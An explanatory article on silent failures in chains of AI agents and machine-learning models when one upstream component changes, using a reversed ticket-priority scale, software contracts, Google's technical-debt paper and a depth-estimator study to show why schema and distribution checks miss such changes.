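# Silent failures when one component changes in a chain of AI agents

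## How a change in one agent can break the next without an error

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps. It has a role, instructions and usually some tools, such as a search engine or access to a database. Developers often connect agents in a chain, so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Each point where one component's output passes to the next is a handoff. The component that produces the output is upstream, and the component that uses it is downstream. Anthropic's Research feature has handoffs of this kind. According to the company's 2025 description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each of them uses several tools in parallel.

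Each agent in a chain makes assumptions about what it receives from the previous one, such as field names, units, or what a number stands for. Often these assumptions are written only in a prompt, or nowhere. A silent failure occurs when an upstream change makes one of them false and the downstream agent goes wrong while every automatic indicator still shows success. Gwen Davis of GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, describes how this looks from outside: the workflow completes and the agents act, but one of them has closed an issue that another had just opened.

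Chains of agents seldom raise an error when they fail. In *MAESTRO*, a test suite built around 12 multi-agent systems, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that about three quarters of the failures in their experiments were silent, meaning the system returned an answer that looked plausible but was unusable. Exceptions and timeouts together made up only about 8%. These figures cover all failures, whether or not anything upstream had changed, and some of the models, including GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

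### What can change, and in which way

A format change alters the shape of an output. For example, a field gets a new name, a date appears in a different notation, or a model starts wrapping its answer in markup. A semantic change alters what an output means but not its shape.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2026) formalizes the first kind of change for tools. It defines a tool's interface as I = (d, s, C), where d is the plain-language description, s is the schema of the tool's arguments (a machine-checkable description of fields, types and allowed values), and C is the set of tools on offer. Drift is an operator Δ that edits d, s or C, for instance by renaming a parameter or adding a similar-looking tool, while the tool itself keeps working as before. In a semantic change, by contrast, s stays the same but the values that fit it take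 on a different meaning.

Either kind can start in several places. The most obvious is the prompt, which a person or a program may edit. *TextGrad*, for example, rewrites prompts automatically to improve results. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026) found that, on a reviewing task, 16.6% of the lines TextGrad edited set the output format. The figure was 4.2% for the paper's own method, which puts the format instructions where the optimiser cannot edit them.

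A model can change even when its prompt stays the same. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of an upgrade that slightly alters a model's output style and causes the downstream parser to crash repeatedly. The paper also lists reusable skills and memory files as sources of drift. Both are part of the harness, the software around a model, including its system prompt, settings, memory, tools and control loop.

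Tools are a separate source of silent failures because other people usually run them. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. Of these, 52 were in the outside services' APIs and 25 were in the wrappers, the code that connects an agent to a service. Missing data or fields were among the most common faults. The audit did not track changes over time, but it shows how much can go wrong in code that the agent's owner did not write.

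Finally, the data or definitions behind an agent may change. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial analytics platform where nothing ensured that two agents used the same version of the plant's station hierarchy. Agents could also call one machine "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". All three were valid text, but only one matched the official list.

### A ticket queue that turns upside down

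An invented example shows how a semantic change can go undetected. A company receives 1,000 support tickets a day. A triage agent reads each ticket and gives it a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A router then sends tickets with priority 1 or 2 to people, passes those with priority 3 to an agent that writes a standard reply, and automatically closes those with priority 4 or 5.

Somebody edits the triage agent's prompt so that its scale matches another department's, where 5 means most urgent. Nobody tells the router's owner. A ticket that used to get the label k now gets 6 − k.

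| Actual urgency | Tickets a day | Old label | Old outcome | New label | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50 | 1 | To a person | 5 | Closed |
| High | 100 | 2 | To a person | 4 | Closed |
| Ordinary | 700 | 3 | Standard reply | 3 | Standard reply |
| Low | 100 | 4 | Closed | 2 | To a person |
| Lowest | 50 | 5 | Closed | 1 | To a person |

The daily counts for labels 1 to 5 are still 50, 100, 700, 100 and 50. People still receive 150 tickets, but they are the wrong ones, and the router closes all 150 urgent tickets. Neither component has made a mistake, since the triage agent is following its new prompt and the router is following its old rules. Support staff would probably notice within a day that every ticket they received was trivial, but a chain with no person at the end would not have that check.

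Suppose the company runs four automatic checks on the triage agent's output.

The first is whether the output parses, that is, whether a program can read it. It parses both before and after the edit, because a line such as `{"ticket": 4821, "priority": 5}` is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data.

The second check compares the output with a schema, which requires a `priority` field holding a whole number from 1 to 5. The output passes. Davis calls typed schemas "table stakes" for multi-agent systems, and they stop renamed fields and wrong types at the handoff, but they don't check whether the values are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models that kept to the schema more than 97% of the time got between 17% and 31% of the individual values wrong. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents that take orders, the strongest model produced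 schema-valid output every time and the right result in 81% to 83% of cases. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, also reached 100% validity once the system enforced the schema, but only 2% of its results were correct.

Enforcement does help a little when the format is the problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid tool calls from 84.5% to 100%, and its accuracy from 52% to 57.5%. That is about the gain one would expect from fixing calls that were correct in substance but badly written. Accuracy did not change for two models whose calls were already valid. Most of the models in these three studies are small, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. But a better model would not help with the tickets, because every label is correct on the new scale.

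The third check compares the distribution of labels with the day before. It finds no change, because the five counts are the same, and so are the mean of 3 and any other statistic computed from them. This happens because the example's histogram is symmetrical. With 20 tickets at one end and 80 at the other, the reversal would swap the two numbers and the check would raise an alarm. Real queues are rarely symmetrical, so a distribution check is worth having. However, it also raises an alarm when the incoming tickets change and the agent does not, for instance when an outage sends in 300 urgent tickets, and it can never detect an exchange between groups of equal size.

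The fourth check uses test tickets whose correct outcome a person has already decided. A ticket reporting that no customer can pay should reach a person. After the edit, the router closes it, so the check fails.

Even this check can miss the change. The reversal doesn't affect the 700 ordinary tickets, so 70% of all tickets are still handled correctly, and an alarm set to go off below 65% would not trigger. A random sample of three tickets has a 34% chance of containing only ordinary ones (0.7³); with ten tickets the chance falls to about 3%. Whoever changed the scale may well have updated the expected labels in the triage agent's own test, which then passes. A separate test of the router also passes if its priorities were typed in by hand on the old scale. Only a test that follows a ticket through both components to its final outcome catches the change.

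Engineers call this kind of test a regression test when they run it after each change to check that what used to work still does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recommend building such tests into the release process for agents, because providers update their models often and even a small edit to a prompt can change behaviour.

### Contracts and replacements

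Software engineers had terms for these assumptions long before language models. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) proposed that every routine in a program should have a contract made up of a precondition, which states what must be true when another part of the program calls the routine, and a postcondition, which states what the routine guarantees in return. Meyer compared this to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must provide a parcel that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and must pay 100 francs. In return, the courier must deliver the parcel within four hours, but has no obligation to the client if it weighs 8 kilograms.

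Contracts settle whose fault a failure is. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, a broken postcondition a bug in the routine. They also make it unnecessary for everyone to check everything. When one step follows another, Meyer pointed out, the second needs no test of its input as long as the postcondition of the first implies the precondition of the second. For a chain of agents that is the condition to maintain at each handoff:

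postcondition(triage) ⇒ precondition(router)

The router's precondition is that the priority is a whole number from 1 to 5 and that 1 is the most urgent. After the edit, the triage agent's output still meets the first condition but not the second. If the company had written the contract down, the person editing the prompt could have known that the change would break it. Without a contract, neither component has a bug, strictly speaking.

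Writing the clause down is easier than checking it. Meyer's assertions are expressions that a computer evaluates while the program runs, and 1 ≤ priority ≤ 5 is easy to evaluate. Checking "A ticket with priority 1 is urgent" would require a function that reads a ticket and judges its urgency, which is the job the company gave to the triage agent. A second model could judge urgency, but it would sometimes be wrong. Because a language model's output meets any requirement only most of the time, some researchers have proposed agent contracts that include probabilities.

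An update to an agent replaces one component with another under the same name. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, worked out when a replacement of this sort is safe. Their subject was object-oriented programming, where a program written for objects of type T may receive objects of a subtype S. They required that any property one can prove about objects of type T should also hold for objects of type S. For a single operation this comes down to two implications:

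precondition(old) ⇒ precondition(new)

postcondition(new) ⇒ postcondition(old)

A replacement agent must accept every input the original accepted, and its output must meet every guarantee the original made. Meyer applies the same rule to subcontractors. A new triage agent that handled only English tickets, where the old one took any language, would break the first requirement, and the reversed scale breaks the second.

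Liskov and Wing also explained why a type checker, which compares only the forms of inputs and outputs, is too weak to enforce the rule. A stack and a queue can both have a `put` operation that adds an item and a `get` operation that removes one, with identical types. But the stack returns the newest item and the queue returns the oldest, so a program written for one will probably fail with the other. The two triage agents differ similarly, since they return the same fields with the same range of values but in the opposite order.

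The rule permits a replacement to do more than the original, but this is less safe with agents than it sounds. Suppose the new triage agent adds a sentence of explanation to each label. Ordinary code that looks up `priority` ignores the explanation, but a downstream language model receives it as part of its input and may act on it. Liskov and Wing addressed a related problem with the extra operations of a subtype, which other approaches had mostly ignored. They concluded that these operations matter when several programs share an object, because one program can encounter effects caused by another.

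### A parser stops where a model guesses

In ordinary software, a format change usually causes a visible error. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work in pairs, contains a typical case. One agent renamed the function `edit_file` to `edit_files` and made it accept several files, but its partner kept writing code for the old version. When the benchmark merged their work, the code received a list of files instead of a single name. The program stopped with a "no such file" error, which showed the developer where to look.

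If a language model replaces that code, there may be no error message. *The Output Coupling Trap* (2026), a practitioner's post, describes an agent that returns a numbered list with confidence scores and a second agent that selects the items scored above 0.8. If the first agent changes its output format, the second interprets the new output in some way and continues. The post is based on experience and includes no measurements of its own.

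Researchers have tested the milder part of the claim, that models cope with unfamiliar formats. Rabanser and colleagues took a simulated customer-service desk and changed the format of its tools' replies but not their content. They changed the key `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, and wrapped the whole reply in an extra layer of structure. They divided each agent's accuracy under the altered conditions by its normal accuracy. For most of the 15 models, the ratio was close to its maximum of 1, though they caution that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

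A model's habit of interpreting its input is mostly a strength, and it often repairs the damage from pure format changes. But the model does the same when the input alone isn't enough to determine the correct reading. Suppose the edit had renamed `priority` to `urgency` and kept 1 as the top level. A router made of ordinary code would stop at the missing field. A router made of a language model could reasonably read "urgency: 1" as low urgency and produce well-formed output, which the next agent would build on. *Dittany* (2026), which proposes a way to repair multi-agent systems while they run, describes this last step, in which a downstream agent produces well-formed output from an intermediate result that looks plausible but lacks enough support.

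A language model that receives the ticket's text along with the number could detect the reversed scale, because "no customer can pay" conflicts with "lowest priority". A router written in ordinary code cannot detect the reversal if it receives only the number.

### Be liberal in what you accept

Internet engineers have argued for decades about whether receivers should tolerate faulty input. The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol advised programmers to be conservative in what their software sends and liberal in what it receives, because two people may read the same specification differently. This advice became famous as the robustness principle. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) credits it to Jon Postel and argues that if clients rely only on a service's essential features and the service allows for clients' mistakes, the two are more likely to work together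 despite remaining bugs. A 1996 version of the principle also advised that receivers should, when in doubt, discard faulty input silently unless the specification calls for an error message.

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) objects to part of the robustness principle, the tolerance of input that the specification does not provide for. It does not object to software that survives defects and attacks. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the long-term design of the Internet, published the paper as RFC 9413. The paper mentions readings of the principle under which the receiver processes a faulty message according to the sender's "inferred intent", which is roughly what a language model does with everything it receives.

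They argue that tolerating errors entrenches them over time. When a sender contains an error that receivers accept, nothing fails, so nobody corrects the sender, and others copy the error or come to depend on it. Anyone who writes a new receiver must then tolerate it too, until the error is effectively part of the standard. Workarounds entrench errors in the same way. For example, some servers for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, broke off the connection whenever a client's opening message ended in an empty extension. The bug was in the servers, but so many had it that client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid it.

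Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which software that receives something the specification does not cover stops with a fatal error, so that a person finds out and repairs the cause. They say this requires strict receivers to be common enough for a faulty sender to connect to one. It also requires somebody to be able to update the software, which is not possible for every device on the Internet. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the guidance applies in all situations.

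A chain of agents inside one company meets the conditions fairly well, since the same people can often change both ends of a handoff. A strict parser between the triage agent and the router would turn a renamed field into an error within seconds, but it would not catch the reversed scale, because a 5 is still a valid value. It can catch a change of meaning only if the producer deliberately changes the form too, by renaming the field or giving the output a new version number that the old router rejects. Data contracts, which are versioned agreements between those who produce data and those who use it, depend on producers doing this, which requires somebody to know that the meaning has changed. The person who edited the prompt was in a position to know. If a vendor instead updates the underlying model, and the triage agent begins to give a 3 to tickets that used to get a 2, there may be nobody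 who knows that the output needs a new version number.

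## Google's account of hidden technical debt in machine-learning systems

Engineers at Google described this kind of problem in 2015, well before chains of language-model agents came into use. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes trained models that make narrow predictions, such as whether a user will click on an advert or whether a message is spam. One model's predictions often become inputs to another, so these systems have handoffs too, though they usually pass a number.

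The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the extra work that moving quickly creates later. A team that skips tests to meet a deadline borrows time, which is sometimes worthwhile, and the extra time that later changes take is the interest. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning adds debt that the usual repairs, such as tidying code and writing unit tests, do not remove, because it lies in the connections between models and data.

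"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is based on engineering experience. It reports no experiment or count of incidents, most of its examples are hypothetical, and its acknowledgements credit "accumulated folk wisdom". The only loss it puts a figure on, Knight Capital's $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently came from obsolete code, not a changed input. In the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called it a position paper and asked for case studies of real systems, while another had personally run into nearly all of the pitfalls. The Google team agreed that more evidence would help, but replied that theirs was the first paper to explore these issues in detail and that they had to choose between breadth and depth in eight pages. The paper is good evidence that experienced engineers recognized these failures, but it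 doesn't reliably show how often they happen.

### Entanglement

A trained model combines many input signals and learns how much weight to give each. If the values of one signal change, the best weights for all the others may change too. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", or CACE. For example, a model might predict ice-cream sales from temperature and hours of sunshine. If engineers switch to a noisier thermometer and retrain the model, it will rely more on sunshine, and a later fault in the sunshine data will do more damage than it would have before. CACE also applies to training settings, the threshold at which training stops and the choice of training data.

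One remedy is to keep models separate and combine their answers, which works well when a problem splits naturally into parts. In many other cases, a combination does well only because its members make different mistakes, so the models are still entangled. Suppose three models label ten messages as spam or not spam, and the majority decides. The first is wrong on messages 1, 2 and 3, the second on 4, 5 and 6, and the third on 7, 8 and 9. Each model gets 70% right, but the vote gets all ten right because no two models are wrong on the same message. Engineers then improve the third model so that it errs only on messages 1 and 4. Its accuracy rises to 80%, but the vote's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, because the third model now shares each of its mistakes with another model.

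### Correction cascades

A correction cascade begins when a team has a model m for problem A, needs one for the slightly different problem A′, and trains a small second model that takes m's output and learns the correction, instead of starting afresh. Someone else may later build a third model on top of the second.

Suppose m estimates delivery times and was trained mostly on city addresses. For a typical rural address, it predicts 40 minutes when the delivery actually takes 60. The rural team's correction model learns to add 20 minutes, so its customers get accurate estimates. The owners of m then improve it to predict 55 minutes for the same address, which cuts its error from 20 minutes to 5. But the correction model still adds 20, so rural customers are now told 75 minutes, which is 15 too many.

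Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, in which making any one component more accurate harms the whole. The owners of m have a better model that they cannot release alone, and the rural team cannot usefully retrain until they do. Both can move together, but that becomes harder with every model added on top. (Researchers later measured such harm in a driving system, where a better depth estimator made car detection worse.)

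The paper offers two remedies. The owners of m can give it an extra input, such as whether the address is rural, so that it learns the difference itself, but this makes them responsible for another team's problem. Or the rural team can build a separate model, which takes the work that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

### Undeclared consumers

A model's predictions often end up in a log or shared file that anyone can read. An undeclared consumer is a system that uses these predictions as input without the producer's knowledge. In the ticket queue described earlier, somebody in finance might have written a script that reads the triage agent's log and offers a refund to every customer whose ticket has priority 1. When the scale is reversed, the refunds go to the customers with the most trivial complaints. The person editing the prompt could have asked the router's owner about the change, but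 would not have known the script existed.

Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or strict service-level agreements, which are formal commitments about what a service will deliver. They observe that without barriers, engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is most convenient. Restrictions are less convenient because every new use needs somebody's permission. An access list also records who reads a signal but not what they take it to mean. It would have led the editor to the refund script without showing that the script treats 1 as the most urgent level.

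### Unstable data dependencies

Compilers can list the dependencies between pieces of code, but few comparable tools existed for data in 2015. The paper warns that long chains of data dependencies can form unnoticed. A dependency on an input signal is unstable if the signal's behaviour changes over time. This can happen when the signal comes from another model that is updated, or when a different team owns the signal and may change it at any time.

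"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of a miscalibrated signal, one whose values were systematically off. A model that used the signal had probably been fitted to those errors, so silently correcting them would have sudden consequences. The paper gives no figures, but suppose a fraud model reports half the true probability, so that 20% of payments scored 0.10 are fraudulent. A second model decides which payments to hold for inspection, and has learned from past cases to hold any that score 0.10 or more. When the fraud team fixes the calibration, every score doubles, and the second model also starts holding payments with a true risk between 10% and 20%. The company begins to hold up thousands of honest customers, but the fraud model does better on its own tests, and its output still passes a schema check because it is a number between 0 and 1.

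The usual defence is to keep a versioned copy of the fraud model, so that the holding model keeps using the old score until its owners have tested the new one. But the copy goes stale because it isn't trained on new frauds, and somebody has to maintain both versions in the meantime. Data contracts also build on the idea of versioning.

Sculley and colleagues also object to passing predictions as bare numbers. They suggest that a prediction should include information about which model produced it and how to use it. Like a version number on the ticket labels, this information helps only if the fraud team marks its fix as a change. They also describe a tool that lets engineers annotate data sources and input signals so that a program can trace every dependency. The tool makes migration safer but requires engineers to annotate every source and signal.

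### Monitoring

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also recommends live monitoring, because tests before release cannot anticipate a changing world. One check compares the distribution of predicted labels with the distribution of labels observed later. If the holding model treats 3% of payments as fraudulent and only 1% turn out to be, something has changed. The check takes little effort and the paper calls it "surprisingly useful", but a model that ignored its input and always predicted the average would pass. The reversed ticket scale would also pass, because its label counts stay the same. The paper recommends making the comparison separately for different slices of the data, and a slice containing only tickets that mention an outage would expose the reversal at once.

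Another safeguard is a limit on actions, with an alarm when the system reaches it. The limit has to be loose enough to avoid false alarms, so some failures can stay below it. An alarm set at 300 closed tickets a day would not go off after the reversal, because the router closes 150 a day both before and after. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also recommends that upstream producers meet service targets that take the downstream system's needs into account, and that they pass their alarms on to it. Operators need staff to respond to the alarms, or must invest in automatic responses where people would be too slow.

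Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, including Sculley, later tried to turn the advice into a checklist. *The ML Test Score* (2017) sets out 28 tests, which they checked in interviews with the maintainers of 36 systems. One test runs the pipeline from end to end. Another compares a new model's predictions with those of the previous version. A third checks accuracy on subsets of the data, because a 1% gain in overall accuracy can hide a 50% drop in one country. No test was used by more than 80% of the several dozen Google teams surveyed. The paper does not measure how many failures the tests prevented.

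### From trained weights to prompts

Two of these mechanisms, unstable dependencies and undeclared consumers, carry over to agents with little change. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) describes an unstable dependency in which a prompt that worked reliably before a vendor's update may behave differently after it. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), which maps 31 kinds of debt onto agent systems, describes undeclared consumers as agents that rely on another agent's output format without a written specification. The mapping is conceptual, but the paper also reports how many of 60 earlier studies of AI systems dealt with each kind of debt. Six dealt with undeclared consumers, four with correction cascades, four with entanglement, and 27 with a broad category of data problems that includes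 unstable dependencies. These counts reflect what researchers wrote about, which may differ from what goes wrong most often.

Correction cascades are harder to match to a problem in agent chains. Hydari and colleagues propose "prompt cascades", in which a team keeps adding instructions such as "respond in JSON" until nobody can edit the prompt safely. This happens inside one prompt, whereas Sculley's cascade runs from model to model. A closer counterpart would be a line in one agent's prompt that compensates for another agent's error. Suppose the triage agent rates billing complaints one level too low, and somebody tells the next agent to raise them by one. If a model upgrade then fixes the triage agent's error, the next agent still raises the ratings, and billing complaints end up one level too high.

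The deeper difference is where the assumption is kept. In the 2015 systems, a downstream model adapts to upstream errors during training, without anyone deciding that it should, and the result can't be read in the model's weights. With agents, a developer usually makes the adaptation by adjusting a prompt until the chain gives good results. The correction for billing complaints is a sentence that anyone can find and delete in a minute, without retraining. But a regularly retrained model will eventually adapt to a changed input, while the sentence stays the same until somebody remembers why it is there and changes it.

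Prompts also leave out many requirements. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models inferred 41.1% of unstated requirements by default, but that these incomplete prompts were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed, sometimes losing more than 20% in accuracy. An agent's developer therefore relies partly on behavior stored in trained weights, which belong to the vendor. Writing down every requirement did not reliably solve this, because models follow long lists of instructions imperfectly and the requirements can conflict.

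Entanglement within a single agent looks much as it did in 2015, because a new line in a prompt can alter how the model treats the other lines. Entanglement between agents is weaker, because each agent affects the next only through what it hands over or what they share, such as memory. Even so, Hydari or a co-author observed an insurance workflow in which agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another, and a change to one step could require validating the whole chain again.

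### Changing nothing

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organizations about their work building software-engineering agents, which write, test and repair code. The interviews took place between February and May 2026 and lasted 60 to 75 minutes each. Three researchers sorted the transcripts into themes and settled disagreements by discussion. They sent a draft to 15 of the interviewees, and the eight who replied all agreed with it. The team then surveyed 80 other builders, 55 of them recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants.

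Some interviewees described the reverse of Sculley's principle, and the paper calls this reversal "change nothing, change everything". A team leaves its code, prompts and tools alone, but the whole system gets better or worse because the provider updates the model. One interviewee's team kept having to switch models, because a small model that suited a task could fall behind an updated one within days. In the 2015 paper's terms, this is an unstable data dependency seen from the consumer's side, but the signal's owner is now often another company, which has thousands of customers and has never seen their prompts.

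Model improvements also caused trouble. Teams had built rules and fallbacks around the weaknesses of earlier models, and one interviewee said that with a stronger model these "turned into shackles". Such workarounds are a hand-written correction cascade on top of the vendor's model. The study's advice is to separate durable parts of the harness, such as context management, from parts that only compensate for a current weakness, and 67.9% of survey respondents rated this as effective.

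The study shows that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, all 20 described systems they had built themselves, and the paper quotes only four of them on this subject. Many of the systems were probably single agents rather than chains.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives a more detailed example. Its Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish long tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could take in, so engineers had the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent with a structured handoff. The next model they used, Opus 4.5, did not do this, and the resets became "dead weight". They added cost and delay, and no error message would have pointed to them. Unlike the extra 20 minutes in the delivery example, though, they did not make the output wrong.

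Finding such leftovers is slow. An engineer at Anthropic who tried to simplify a chain of planning, coding and evaluating agents first cut it back radically, but could not reproduce the original performance and found it hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better, but each removal needs its own evaluation. One of Lyu's interviewees pointed out that the same model and harness can score differently on two runs, so the team has to repeat runs to find out whether a drop was due to chance. The same interviewee considered even one full run for every code change too expensive.

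## An upgraded depth estimator that made car detection worse

In the delivery example, the harm ends once the rural team retrains its correction model on the improved estimates. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining does not always help. They replaced the depth estimator in a driving system with one that scored better on its own test, retrained the car detector that used its output, and found that the detector got worse. The system consists of vision models, not language-model agents.

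Wu and colleagues call this a self-defeating improvement. Let v be an upstream model, v′ its replacement and w a model downstream of it. After the replacement, engineers retrain w by the same procedure on the output of v′, which gives w′. Each model has its own test with a loss ℓ, where lower is better. The update is self-defeating if, for at least one downstream model,

ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v) but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

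### The driving experiment

Two cameras mounted side by side record an object at slightly different horizontal positions. This offset, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. The object's distance, or depth, is C / disparity, where C depends on the cameras. In the experiment, a depth model estimated the disparity of every pixel, and a simple program with no trained parts turned the estimates into a cloud of points in space, like the one a laser scanner produces. One detector then used the images and the points to find cars, and another used them to find pedestrians. Wu and colleagues tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on images from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes.

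They trained the old depth model to minimize average error in depth and the new one to minimize average error in disparity. The test loss, which measured disparity error, improved from 1.28 to 1.21. The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Detector design | Cars: old → new depth model | Pedestrians within 20 m | Pedestrians within 20 m, detector trained only on nearby ones |
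|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 39.91 → 38.75 | 34.42 → 27.64 | 30.53 → 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet | 33.64 → 32.78 | 43.02 → 43.10 | 44.10 → 46.14 |

Car detection fell by about one point with both designs, and the drop was about the same when the researchers scored the same detections on a map seen from above. They give no error bars, so chance may account for part of such a small drop. Better depth does help in general, since the two designs reached 68.06 and 55.46 on cars when given the true disparities.

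The new depth model improved at the wrong distances for detecting cars. If C is 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If the estimated disparity is one pixel too low, the near car appears at 10.3 metres and the far one at 44.4. The far car is off by roughly its own length, but a detection counts only if the predicted and true boxes share at least 70% of the volume they cover together.

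Training on depth error therefore penalizes mistakes about distant objects heavily, while training on disparity error penalizes a one-pixel error equally at any distance. The old model's disparity loss was 1.32 within 20 metres and about 1.1 beyond that. The new model's loss was about 1.2 everywhere. It did better on nearby objects, which lowered the overall average, but worse on distant ones, and most cars in the images are fairly far away.

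*End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2020) had already pointed out that training for disparity makes errors worse for faraway objects. It proposed training the depth model and the detector together, so that detection errors also correct the depth model. Wu and colleagues object that this is often impossible, because the upstream model may belong to a cloud provider or have hundreds of downstream users with conflicting needs, or because some of the models may not allow this kind of training. A simpler precaution would have been to measure the depth model's error in metres as well, or separately for each range of distances.

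The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better. Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points. Frustum PointNet kept its score in three dimensions but dropped from 50.49 to 48.29 in the bird's-eye view. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included pedestrians at all distances. The new model's points for distant pedestrians were noisier, which probably made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data, the new depth model gave better results than the old one with both detectors.

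For Point-RCNN, this only brought the score back to about where it had started. The restricted training data lowered the score with the old depth model from 34.42 to 30.53, and the detector reached 34.20 with the new one. Frustum PointNet ended about three points higher than before the update.

### Three parts of the downstream error

To separate such causes, Wu and colleagues compare the downstream model w with three better ones. The best model anyone could build for the task, with no restriction on its inputs, is w\*. The best possible model that has to work from v's output is w†. The best one of the type the downstream team uses, for example a linear classifier, is w†_H. The distance between w and w\* then splits into three parts:

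loss(w) − loss(w\*) = [loss(w†) − loss(w\*)] + [loss(w†_H) − loss(w†)] + [loss(w) − loss(w†_H)]

The part in the first bracket is the upstream error, which is the loss that remains because v's output lacks something the task needs. The middle bracket is the downstream approximation error, the loss from using a type of model that cannot exploit everything in that output. The last is the downstream estimation error, the loss from training on limited data with an imperfect procedure. An invented example shows how an update can reduce one part and still do harm:

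| Error rate of | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for the task (w\*) | 5% | 5% |
| Best possible use of v's output (w†) | 12% | 10% |
| Best model of the team's type (w†_H) | 14% | 15% |
| Model that training produced (w) | 16% | 19% |

The upstream error falls from 7 points to 5, so the new output contains more of what the task needs. But the approximation error rises from 2 points to 5 and the estimation error from 2 to 4, so the system makes more mistakes overall.

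The upstream error can rise when the two models are scored on different things, as they were for cars. It can also rise when the upstream model improves on cases that don't matter downstream. Wu and colleagues describe an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs almost identically, which leaves a downstream model with little information for telling dog breeds apart.

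They illustrate approximation error with an upstream model that places points on a plane and a downstream model that separates two classes with a straight line. The improved upstream model places the points more accurately, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so the line now fits worse. In their example of estimation error, the downstream model can draw the right curve, but it has only six training examples, which are too few to find it. They attribute the pedestrian result to one of these two downstream errors, without determining which.

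### Errors that used to cancel

With two upstream models, the upstream error also includes what Wu and colleagues call the compatibility error. This measures how much worse the system does with the actual second model than with the one that would best complement the first. Changing the first model also changes which second model would complement it best, so an unchanged second model can become a worse match.

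Suppose one model estimates how long a warehouse will take to pack an order, another estimates the drive, and a third adds the two. The first two models rely on the same guess about when the van will leave. For one order, packing takes 30 minutes and the drive takes 40. The guess is 8 minutes too late, so the packing estimate is 38 minutes and the drive estimate is 32. The errors cancel, and the total of 70 is right. The packing model's developers then stop using the guess, and the model correctly predicts 30 minutes. The drive estimate is still 32, so the total falls to 62, which is 8 minutes too short.

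If the guess were always 8 minutes late, the third model could learn to add 8. But for another order the van leaves later than expected, and the total comes out too long. Retraining cannot fix this unless something in the input shows which way the guess is wrong. The remedy is to fix the driving model as well. Wu and colleagues suggest that the errors of a model that predicts clicks on an advert and one that predicts purchases could be dependent, since nobody can buy without clicking first. They also show that an update can do harm by making one upstream model agree with the other, as in the spam vote.

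### Agents that nobody retrains

When a team upgrades one agent, the next agent usually keeps its model and its prompt. The relevant comparison is then between the old and new upstream outputs with the downstream model w unchanged. This adds another possible loss, which comes from using the old downstream model instead of one adapted to the new output. In the delivery example, this loss is the extra 15 minutes in rural customers' estimated wait. Wu and colleagues retrained their detectors, so their figures leave out this loss and are not an estimate of what happens in a chain of agents.

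The upstream error carries over most directly to chains of agents. For example, a research agent might pass summaries to an agent that checks claims. A new version of the research agent might write shorter summaries that readers prefer but leave out dates and sample sizes. Changing the checking agent's prompt can't restore a missing date, though the agent could look it up if it had access to the original document. The approximation error probably matters less, because a capable language model can use many kinds of input. The estimation error is only loosely comparable to the error that comes from trying out a prompt on a handful of examples.

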